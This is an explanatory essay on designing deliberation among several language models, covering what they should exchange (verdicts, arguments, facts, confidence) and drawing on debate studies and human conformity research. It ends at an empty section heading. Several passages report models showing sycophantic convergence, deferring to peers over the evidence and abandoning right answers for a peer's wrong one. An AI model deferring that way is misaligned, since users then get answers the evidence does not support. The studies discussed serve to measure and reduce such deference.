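# Exchanging arguments, verdicts or both when AI models deliberate

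## What models can tell one another when they deliberate

A developer who wants a more reliable answer can put one question to several large language models, or to several copies of the same one, and take a vote. In a deliberating system, the models also read one another's work before the group settles on an answer. A model's response usually contains a verdict, which is the answer itself (a chosen option, a score or an estimate), and a rationale, which is the argument for it. The response may also include facts, which are pieces of information passed on as received, with no conclusion drawn, and a confidence, which is the model's numerical estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. The designer can choose which of these to share with a model's peers, the other models in the deliberation.

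It matters whether models exchange arguments, verdicts or both, because a peer's argument can expose a mistake, while a peer's verdict can lead a model to adopt an answer that nobody has checked.

### How multi-agent debate works

Most work on the subject starts from a procedure called multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first version May 2023) gives the standard account. Each model first answers the question alone. The software then copies the other models' full responses, including both reasoning and final answer, into each model's next prompt and asks it to update its answer using them as additional information. The models repeat this step for as many rounds as the designer chooses. If they still disagree after the last round, the majority answer stands. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies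 of GPT-3.5 for two rounds, counting the independent answers as the first.

In one of their examples, two models work out how many gems a chest holds if there are 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One model correctly answers 595. The other sets up the equation badly, tries some values and gets 225. After reading its peer's solution, it corrects the number of rubies to 140 but still miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. In the third round it writes that it agrees with the other model and answers 595. The model used its peer's argument in the second round, but it is unclear whether in the third it found its remaining error or just copied the answer.

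When Du and colleagues tested a hundred arithmetic problems, a single model scored 67.0%, a vote among six independent answers 75.0%, and debate 81.8%, though later studies have often found that debate adds little to a vote. They also ran debates in which models saw only one another's final answers, without the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. The MMLU figures come from a hundred questions and have margins of nearly five points each, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Du and colleagues did not test debates in which models saw the reasoning but not the answers, and a designer would need that comparison before deciding to withhold verdicts.

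By default, models still exchange their reasoning and answers together. Under the standard prompt in *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), a model is shown its own last response and those of its peers, then told to reason step by step and put its final answer at the end, so the next reader sees both. Designers have varied other parts of debate more freely. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) varied which models read each other's responses. Six models that each read only two neighbours did about as well on mathematics problems as six that all read one another, and they processed some 40% less text.

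In judged debate, models argue for opposing answers and a separate judge decides. Qian (2026) explains in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that this is meant to help the judge assess answers that the judge might not be able to produce or verify alone, whereas the models in multi-agent debate revise their own answers to improve a joint one.

### One message in five forms

Suppose three models, A, B and C, must choose between three diagnoses for a 46-year-old woman with sudden, sharp chest pain when she breathes in: pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). All three have read the admission summary, which records the pain, a slight fever and a clear chest X-ray. Only C has also read the nurse's note, which mentions a long flight and a swollen calf. Working alone, A and B answer pneumonia and C answers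 pulmonary embolism. C could then send the other two any of these messages.

| Form | What A and B read from C |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Pulmonary embolism." |
| Rationale with its verdict | "The clear X-ray counts against an infection of the lung. A long flight slows the blood in the legs, and swelling in one calf but not the other is a common sign of a clot there. My answer is pulmonary embolism." |
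| Rationale without its verdict | "The clear X-ray counts against an infection of the lung. A long flight slows the blood in the legs, and swelling in one calf but not the other is a common sign of a clot there." |
| Facts only | "Nurse's note: returned from a twelve-hour flight three days ago. Left calf swollen, right calf normal." |
| Verdict with confidence | "Pulmonary embolism, 80%." |

If A and B see only C's verdict, they learn that C disagrees but not why, so they cannot know that C has read a note they have not. With the number in the last row, they also learn how sure C is, but they still cannot check whether 80% is justified. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) list whether models see such scores among the design choices in debate, and suggest that showing them may speed up agreement at the risk of spreading overconfidence.

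Deleting the last sentence of the rationale removes the name of the diagnosis, but a competent reader will guess it from the rest. The facts-only message comes closer to leaving the conclusion to A and B, and software can enforce it. In the fact-forwarding protocols of *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a tool copies facts word for word and the host program rejects any line that is not one of the task's facts. Even so, C chooses which facts to send, so it can argue for a diagnosis without stating it, for example by forwarding the swollen calf and leaving out a cough.

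### Anchoring, conformity and sycophancy

Explanations of why a model moves towards what it has read often use the terms anchoring, conformity and sycophancy. The first two come from psychology, and the third comes from research on how language models treat their users.

Anchoring is the pull that an earlier number or answer exerts on a later judgment, whether or not it is informative. The classic account is Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in groups that started from 10 and 45 in groups that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People also anchor on their own unfinished work. High-school students given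 five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while those who saw the same product in ascending order gave 512 (the answer is 40,320). So a model's own first answer may also act as an anchor, and hiding its peers' verdicts will not remove it.

Language models also anchor on the first argument. In the simulated debates of *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), a study of incivility between models, the model that opened the debate won significantly more than half the time. The paper connects this with anchoring, though a second speaker that agrees too readily would produce the same pattern.

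Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, use the textbook definition of conformity as a change in behaviour or belief that results from real or imagined group pressure. A model can be said to conform when it changes its answer towards that of its peers because they hold it, but the cause is hard to establish. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without showing it any peer's response. The answer still changed in 37% of 5,200 cases. A measure that treats every change of answer after an exchange as conformity therefore includes many changes that come from the model's own instability.

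Sycophancy first meant a model's excessive agreement with its user. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to models in debate, where a model is sycophantic when it agrees excessively with another and puts harmony ahead of its assigned job. A debater's job is to hold on to an accurate position under disagreement, and a judge's is to assess the responses without being won over by polish. Sycophantic convergence occurs when several models defer to one another in this way and settle on an answer that the evidence does not favour.

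Yao and colleagues measure the damage with a disagreement collapse rate. This is the share of debates that do not end with all the models agreeing on the right answer, counting only debates in which they disagreed at first and at least one was right. For two copies of Llama 3.3 on commonsense questions, the rate was 86%. This overstates sycophancy because it includes debates in which the models kept disagreeing and so did not defer to each other.

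Training may partly explain why models agree with one another. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable" and suspected that tuning on human feedback was the cause. When they compared Llama 7B with its feedback-tuned chat version, the share of MMLU debates ending in consensus rose from 74% to 100%. However, a model can express agreement without changing its verdict. Qian had committees of recent models discuss 50 opinion questions. At least 70% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker when the models were told to be friendly, compared with fewer than 20% when they were told to be hostile. Yet in over 90% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first.

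### Wanting to agree and taking others as evidence

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) was the first to separate by experiment two reasons a person may follow a group. Normative influence is influence to conform with another person's positive expectations, and informational influence is influence to accept information from another person as evidence about reality. People may say things they don't believe under purely normative influence, and under purely informational influence they may adopt an opponent's view without wanting to please anyone.

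Deutsch and Gerard's experiment adapted Solomon Asch's line-judging task, in which a participant matches the length of a line after hearing several confederates give the same wrong answer. In the anonymous version, students at New York University sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and lights on a panel showed only the verdicts the other three had supposedly given. Over two series of 18 judgments, in each of which the false majority was wrong 12 times, participants made an average of 5.92 errors in the majority's direction. Deutsch and Gerard told other participants that they belonged to a group and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These participants averaged 12.47 such errors.

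The prize gave people no new reason to think the answers shown by the lights were right, and if anything it should have made them more careful. But seven of the fifteen people in the prize condition mentioned, unprompted, that they felt obliged to the others, while nobody in the condition without a group did. Even without the prize, people made more errors than those judging alone, who averaged well under one error in Asch's work. Deutsch and Gerard attribute these remaining errors to informational influence. That somewhat overstates its role, since many participants had not realized that their answers were anonymous.

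Bito and colleagues applied the distinction to six language models. The prompt put each model in a meeting of twenty that had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple, assigned it a preference for one, and reported that the peers it had asked preferred the other. With four peers, four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret, although the peers' opinions were identical. Five of the six switched more often when the prompt added that the peers had seen the room and recorded the wall colour and lighting, without revealing what they had recorded. The same verdicts therefore had more influence on most of the models when the vote was public, and when the peers appeared to have relevant knowledge. The size of these effects may not carry over to a diagnosis, because a preference assigned by a prompt is easy to give up and the choice of fruit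 has no right answer. Switching more often when the ballot is named also doesn't show that a model wants approval, since the terms of the distinction describe only what changes the model's output.

In the medical example, C reads two verdicts of "pneumonia" from its peers. It may move towards that diagnosis because it tends to conform, or because it treats its peers as competent readers of the same summary, in which case their verdicts are evidence and some movement is reasonable. C's next answer will look the same either way.

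### Two opposed hopes

Hiding peers' verdicts from a model might make it weigh their arguments. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Answer Sharing* that standard debate shows models their peers' answers without requiring them to engage with any particular claim, so a majority can suppress sound reasoning. Wu and colleagues want models to change position because an argument is valid, not because many peers or confident ones hold a view. Instead of hiding verdicts, Bao and colleagues required models to support, rebut, refine or question a specific peer's reasoning, which raised individual accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average over ordinary debate. This result supports their criticism of standard debate but doesn't show that hiding verdicts would fix the problem.

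The opposite hope is that verdicts are useful evidence, so deleting them loses information. Deutsch and Gerard thought it unsurprising that people treat the judgments of others as evidence, and compared it to checking one's eye against a measuring instrument. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, add that visible disagreement prompts a model to think again. In their mathematical model, a member that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer with probability *c* and otherwise states its own. A member that states the majority's answer also adopts it privately with probability *a*. A member that states its own answer may reconsider in light of the dissent around it, and γ measures how far this favours the right answer over the wrong one.

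When nearly everyone starts out wrong, the number of members who are right changes each round by a factor of 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ. It grows only if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, or equivalently if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). With γ at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the group can recover as long as members hide their dissent less than about 55% of the time. Experiments agreed with the formula at one extreme. When the researchers forced AI models always to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly vanished.

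This is evidence for letting dissent show, but "withholding" here means that a model states an answer different from its private one. Removing every verdict hides both the dissent and the false agreement, and Mansuri and colleagues did not test that. Their argument also requires γ to be positive. When reconsideration leads to the wrong answer more often than to the right one, visible dissent does harm.

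Verdicts are also weaker evidence when they share a source. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) points out that several reports may reflect independent observations or may repeat one original assertion. A reader who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which. A and B both answered pneumonia after reading the same summary, so C would be wrong to count their answers as two separate examinations of the patient.

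Hao and colleagues' data offer some support for both hopes. In 960 of the 3,277 cases where a copy of GPT-4o had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' verdicts. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Hiding the verdicts would have prevented the 295 new errors but also the 349 corrections, leaving 54 fewer right answers.

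## Collecting each model's own answer before any exchange

Multi-agent debate normally begins with each model answering alone. The software guarantees this by calling every model separately and holding the responses until all have arrived. If it stores the verdict, rationale and confidence as separate items, the designer can decide later which to share with the other models.

In the medical example, C answers pulmonary embolism before it has seen that A and B both chose pneumonia. Had the models answered in turn, with C last, C might have answered pneumonia too, and nobody would have known that the only model that had read the nurse's note leaned towards another diagnosis. The designer can also take a vote on the stored answers without any debate and compare the result with the debated answer. The main benefit of keeping the first answers private, though, is that it protects the independence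 of the models' errors.

### What independent errors are worth

If three voters are each right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such voters, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. If the voters always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter. Voting lowers accuracy when independent voters are each right less than half the time. With three who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

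Real voters usually fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *n* correlated voters into a number of effective independent voters:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two voters' correctness, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 when one voter's mistake gives no information about another's, and 1 when they always err together. With three voters and *r* = 0.5, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5.

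*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the share of votes that are right. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p* be the chance that it is right. With *n* independent voters, the variance of the share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A correlation of *r* between voters multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because shared errors do not cancel out. The effective number is the number of independent voters that would give the same variance. As *n* grows, it rises toward a limit of 1/*r*. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

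The effective number does not determine how often the majority is right, however. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all copy one answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer independently. For three voters who are each right 70% of the time, with *r* = 0.5, the majority is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4% = 74.2% of the time. With nine voters this rises to 80.1%, although the effective number rises only from 1.5 to 1.8. The majority's accuracy also depends on the pattern of errors. At the same individual accuracy and correlation, a majority of three is right 80.5% of the time if the voters err only one at a time or all together, and 59.5% of the time if no voter ever errs alone. A designer who has test questions with known answers should measure the majority's accuracy directly and use the effective number to help explain a disappointing result.

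### Copies, different models and different information

Collecting answers privately stops models from influencing one another, but it does not remove the similarities they already have. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, collected separate first answers from copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a scale where 1 means that every copy gives the same answer, agreement before any exchange was 0.97 on hard multiple-choice questions and 0.51 on arithmetic word problems, where wrong answers can take many forms. The copies therefore had very little to debate on the multiple-choice questions. These figures should not be used in the formula for *r*, because they measure how often the copies gave the same answer, not how strongly their correctness was correlated.

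Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation of their errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation of independent voters with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel.

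Panels may still be worth using despite this result, for two reasons. First, Kohli's data treats the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. Second, finding the best model requires checking them all against known answers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a family was worth more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

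Replacing one or two of a panel's most accurate models with weaker ones can make the panel more accurate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 models and replaced at most two. The models they removed ranked in the top six and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, but the panel's accuracy rose by 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points because the removed models had largely duplicated others. The gain is small, and finding the swaps required known answers. A replacement can also be too weak to help. Even if their errors were fully independent, which never happens in a real panel, three voters would each need to be right about 64% of the time to match a single voter who is right 70% of the time.

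A designer with only one model can still look for variety among its answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, sample more first answers than they need and start the debate from a subset with as many distinct answers as possible, which makes the right answer more likely to be present. Combined with training models to state and use confidence, this method beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six benchmarks. Their proof assumes that more distinct answers never make a debate less likely to succeed, which looks doubtful when the model is usually right. If eight of ten samples give 595 and the other two give 560 and 225, a debate among the three distinct answers starts with one vote for each and ignores that 595 was sampled eight times. It would be sensible to keep all the samples so that a vote among them remains possible.

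Models can also differ in what they have read. A misleading admission summary given to A, B and C may mislead all three, even if different companies built them. Dividing the evidence makes such shared errors less likely, but each model then answers from less of it, and the first-round vote becomes a poor guide. A and B outvote C because they have not seen the nurse's note. So when all the evidence fits into every prompt, giving all of it to every model is the safer default. When it doesn't fit, the first answers mainly show what each part of the evidence suggests, and the models need an exchange before they vote.

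### Estimating, talking and estimating again

Researchers who study expert judgement developed such procedures long before language models existed. In estimate-talk-estimate, group members each write down a private estimate, discuss the question, and then privately estimate again. In 1973, Gustafson and colleagues compared this with individuals working alone, groups that talked before making any estimate, and groups that exchanged written estimates without talking. Estimate-talk-estimate gave the most accurate results. The comparison with groups that talked first is the most relevant to private first answers, because both kinds of group held a discussion.

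The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more elaborate descendant that also borrows from the Delphi method of repeated anonymous estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. Before the first round, experts may consult anyone except one another. For each quantity, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a figure for how sure they are that the truth lies in their range. They give the bounds first so that they don't anchor on the best guess. The organisers then circulate a graph of everyone's estimates under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of what could make the true value higher or lower, without aiming for consensus. Afterwards each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the organisers average these.

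The guide also advises holding back background data until the discussion, because experts may anchor on it even when it is irrelevant. This is a reason to leave example answers and earlier estimates out of a language model's first prompt, but not to leave out evidence the model needs to answer the question.

In the guide's worked example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first, private estimates averaged 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, against a true value of 0.14. All but one of the experts had started at 0.50 or below, so taking the median of the private estimates would have removed most of the error without any discussion.

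Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, which tested the protocol in natural resource management. Pooled judgements almost always beat those of individuals, and the round of feedback and revision improved the results further. These findings support the protocol as a whole but do not isolate the contribution of the private first round, which the comparison by Gustafson and colleagues does isolate.

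### Whether a model should see its own first answer

An expert who has written down an estimate may become attached to it. Software can avoid this with a model by leaving its first answer out of the next prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of doing so in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt asked for a final answer and either displayed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included another model's verdict and stated that model's accuracy, between 50% and 100%. The verdict agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could set its verdict and accuracy. They tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these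 conditions.

| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all conditions | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its answer, opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |

Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible and it received no advice. When the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often when it was visible (33.2% of the time) as when it was hidden (31.3%). The effect therefore depended on the answer being Gemma's own, which ordinary anchoring does not explain. When the researchers planted a wrong answer to a very easy question, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying.

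*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related bias, in which six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident it is reduced the overconfidence, so a designer who wants to record confidence in the first round could ask for it that way.

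Hiding a model's first answer from it can also make its final confidence less accurate. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, with what Bayes' rule implies. When the first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have. Even when the prompt put the adviser's accuracy at 50%, which is chance on these questions, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above roughly 0.77. On average, its final confidence in its first choice was 0.30 too low when that choice was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Gemma's tendency to stick with an answer it could see had been offsetting its overreaction to the other model's answer, and hiding the first answer removed that offset.

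Models differ in how often they abandon a first answer they can see. Under opposing advice, OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer 36.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 81.8% when it was hidden, a pattern similar to Gemma's. GPT-4o changed its answer 83.8% of the time even when its first answer was visible. These experiments gave advice only as a verdict with an accuracy rating, so they don't show how the models would have responded to an argument.

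In debates with full responses, deference to peers seems to be the more common problem. *When Identity Skews Debate* compared prompts that labelled each response as the model's own or a peer's with prompts that didn't. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the labels shifted the model towards its peer's answer. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B took the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements with labels and 51% without. Removing the labels cut its rate of switching from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64%, but cut its rate of switching from a wrong answer to a peer's right one by only 15%.

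This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model defends an answer because it is its own. The results may differ because the debate prompts supplied whole arguments, while Gemma saw only a single letter, but neither study varied whether the model saw an argument or just a letter.

Hiding a model's first answer also does not make the model neutral. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three copies of a model diagnose diseases from symptoms over several rounds, each reading its own last answer and one neighbour's. For Llama 3.1 70B, assuming a constant pull towards an underlying belief, often some way from the first answer, improved predictions of new runs. For gpt-oss-20b, the same assumption made predictions worse. This is tentative, with only 30 runs per model, but it suggests that for some models a single first answer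 is a rough sample of what the model would say, and that collecting several would give a better record.

The best default for most debates seems to be showing a model its first response without saying whose it is. The model keeps the reasoning it has already done, and no label leads it to give extra weight to its own answer or its peer's.

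## What happens when verdicts are shared without reasons

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how verdicts shared without reasons affect people. Most of their experiments find that these verdicts bring people's answers closer together without making the group more accurate. The clearest exceptions involve numerical estimates.

### Wrong majorities and shared estimates

Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments show how strongly other people's verdicts can sway someone. Students answered after a row of confederates, who named the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 trials. On those 12 trials, the 123 students in Asch's main series went along with the majority in about 37% of their answers, though about a quarter of the students never did. When one confederate gave the right answer, errors fell by roughly three quarters. But Asch made the majority wrong on purpose, so his design could show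 only the harm that verdicts do, and a fair test would need peers who are right as often as real ones.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, ran such a test with 144 students in Zurich. Groups of twelve gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Between estimates, they saw nothing from the others on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and all twelve estimates on the remaining two. They sat in separate cubicles and were paid only for accuracy, so they had no reason to agree just for the sake of agreeing.

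Seeing the others' estimates made the answers converge but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. To see how both can happen, suppose the truth is 200 and three people say 100, 160 and 280. Their squared errors average 6,000, but their mean is 180, which has a squared error of only 400. The difference of 5,600 is the variance of the three estimates. For any set of estimates, the group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance. If all three people move to 180, the average individual squared error falls from 6,000 to 400 while the group's stays at 400. The students in Zurich must likewise have become more accurate as individuals, on average, but sharing could do little to improve their combined estimate because it already used everyone's first answer.

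Convergence also made the groups look more reliable than they were. As the estimates converged, their range shifted so that the truth lay closer to its edge than before, yet the students became more confident than those who had seen nothing from the others. A developer who assumes that close agreement after an exchange of verdicts is a sign of accuracy would make the same mistake.

### When exchanging estimates helps

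Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable result. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized one or a control condition without social information. Becker (2018), in a dissertation of the same title that includes the experiment, reports that exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate in decentralized networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. In centralized networks, a few members have far more influence than the rest, and the result depends on how accurate those few are.

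An average can improve in this way when people whose estimates are further off revise them more. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people say 90 and 160, for an average of 125. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, and the second moves halfway towards the first, they end at 97 and 125, and the average falls to 111. Neither has given a reason, but the first person's reluctance to move has served as a signal of accuracy.

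The shape of the network does not explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no such gain, since everyone in their groups also had an equal view of the others. Their experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement, as it had only 24 combinations of group and question in each condition, and the groups' error did fall slightly. The two studies also combined estimates differently. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean because a few enormous guesses can distort the ordinary average. On the murder question, where the truth was 198, the ordinary average of first estimates was 838 and the geometric mean was 174. Becker and colleagues used the ordinary average, which leaves more error for an exchange to correct.

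Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a broader explanation, which they tested on four published experiments with 2,885 people. They assume that interaction gives one member, who could be anyone, an extra weight ω in the group's average:

group estimate = ω × (that member's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average of all first estimates)

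Suppose the truth is 100 and five people say 60, 80, 90, 120 and 1,000, which average 270. If ω is 1/3 and the extra weight goes to the person who said 90, the group estimate falls to 210. Giving the extra weight to any of the first four people would improve the estimate, while giving it to the fifth would make it worse. Influence therefore tends to help when most estimates are low and a few are huge, and the experiments found the same. When first estimates were closer to a symmetrical bell curve, influence tended to make the group less accurate.

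As with the starfish estimates, though, taking the median, which is 90 here, would give much of this benefit without any exchange. The benefit may also be limited to quantities. When models vote on a diagnosis, an absurd answer counts as one vote like any other, so there is no outsized error for an exchange to correct.

### Hidden profiles and attention to the facts

Verdicts can also distract people from the evidence. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are tasks whose right answer appears only when members combine facts that they hold separately. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, used one in which a committee of three chooses a new professor. Leaving out neutral facts, the candidates look like this:

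| Candidate | What one member knows | What the three know together |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 8 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| B | 5 strengths, 1 weakness | 5 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| C | 3 strengths, 1 weakness | 5 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

Every member knows all of A's weaknesses but only half of A's strengths, so B looks best until the members pool what they know. The chest-pain case is easier, because the model that has read the nurse's note can reach the right diagnosis alone.

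Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first hidden-profile experiment in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did in the hidden profiles. Groups often fail because they negotiate between members' first preferences instead of pooling the facts. They also spend more time on facts that everyone knows, since more people can bring those up.

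Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested whether learning other members' preferences leads to worse decisions. In the first three of their four experiments, participants read some of the facts about a set of job candidates. Some then saw invented preferences attributed to the other group members, and the rest saw none. Everyone then received the facts the other members held, but those who had seen preferences were less likely to find the best candidate. In the third experiment, this was true even when one of the invented preferences was for the best candidate.

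The preferences did harm by reducing the attention people paid to the new facts, as a memory test helped to show. The first two experiments ruled out the explanations that people were defending their own position or had more to read. *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes the fourth experiment, in which 60 groups of three students met face to face. Groups that began by sharing their preferences again did worse.

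This is the most direct evidence from studies of people for withholding verdicts at the start of a discussion. It may not fully apply to language models, because a person who has heard the others' choices can skim the facts that follow, while a model processes its whole prompt. The model may still give those facts too little weight.

People's own first verdicts mislead them too, because people tend to rate facts that support their first choice higher than facts that count against it. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason even if their members exchanged every relevant fact.

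Withholding verdicts also hides disagreement, and disagreement can help a group. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four options. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups that began divided did better, even when nobody started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. This is compatible with Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's result, because the 2006 experiment compared divided groups with united ones and did not test the effect of revealing preferences. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from division, with 12% of divided groups and 24% of united ones choosing correctly.

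Hastie, Penrod and Pennington drew a related distinction in *Inside the Jury* (1983), after watching mock juries deliberate on a filmed murder trial. A verdict-driven jury votes early, and its members then cite evidence for the side they have taken. An evidence-driven jury first tries to agree on what happened and votes late. The evidence-driven juries examined the evidence more thoroughly. But the juries chose their own style, so the evidence-driven ones may have voted late and examined the evidence thoroughly because their jurors were more careful.

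### The first speaker and the information cascade

When participants announce their verdicts in turn, the order also matters. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models a group that has to settle on a number. Over several rounds, members take turns announcing their current estimates, and the others adjust theirs after each announcement. Members who regard one another as equally reliable move halfway towards each speaker. Members also give reasons, but in the model these only help listeners judge one another's reliability.

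Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that such a group of equals reaches a consensus in which the first speaker's original estimate has the most weight. With three members, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, because the second member moves halfway towards the first before speaking. Suppose A, B and C put the chance of a pulmonary embolism at 10%, 20% and 80%. The group settles on about 23% if they speak in that order, but about 53% if C speaks first and A last.

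In simulations, the first speaker often kept an advantage even when the other members were more reliable. But Hartmann and Rafiee Rad found no established empirical evidence of this effect in human groups. Ordinary multi-agent debate avoids it because the models do not answer in turn.

Speaking in turn can also produce an information cascade, in which people who see only others' choices rationally ignore their own evidence. Two papers described this process in 1992, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and each person gets a private clue that points to the right one 70% of the time. People choose in turn and see all earlier choices but not each other's clues.

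1. The first person follows their own clue, so the others can infer what it was.
2. If the second person's clue conflicts with the first person's choice, the two clues cancel out. Assume that the second person then follows their own clue. Either way, the second choice also reveals a clue.
3. If the first two people both chose X, the third knows of two clues for X. Even if the third person's own clue points to Y, it cancels only one of them, and X is still 70% likely to be right. The third person therefore chooses X whatever their clue says.
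4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third choice, faces the same situation and also chooses X, as does everyone afterwards.

If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel and the process starts again with the third. Both clues in a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. A cascade therefore settles on the right answer 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of the time, however many people join it. If nine people each voted privately on their own clue, the majority would be right 90.1% of the time. Each later person does better by joining the cascade than by relying on their own clue, which is right 70% of the time, but the group never uses the clues they ignore.

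Having models answer separately before they debate prevents a cascade in the first round. In later rounds, a model's verdict may already reflect the verdicts it has read, and so may not be independent evidence.

### Models that see only their peers' answers

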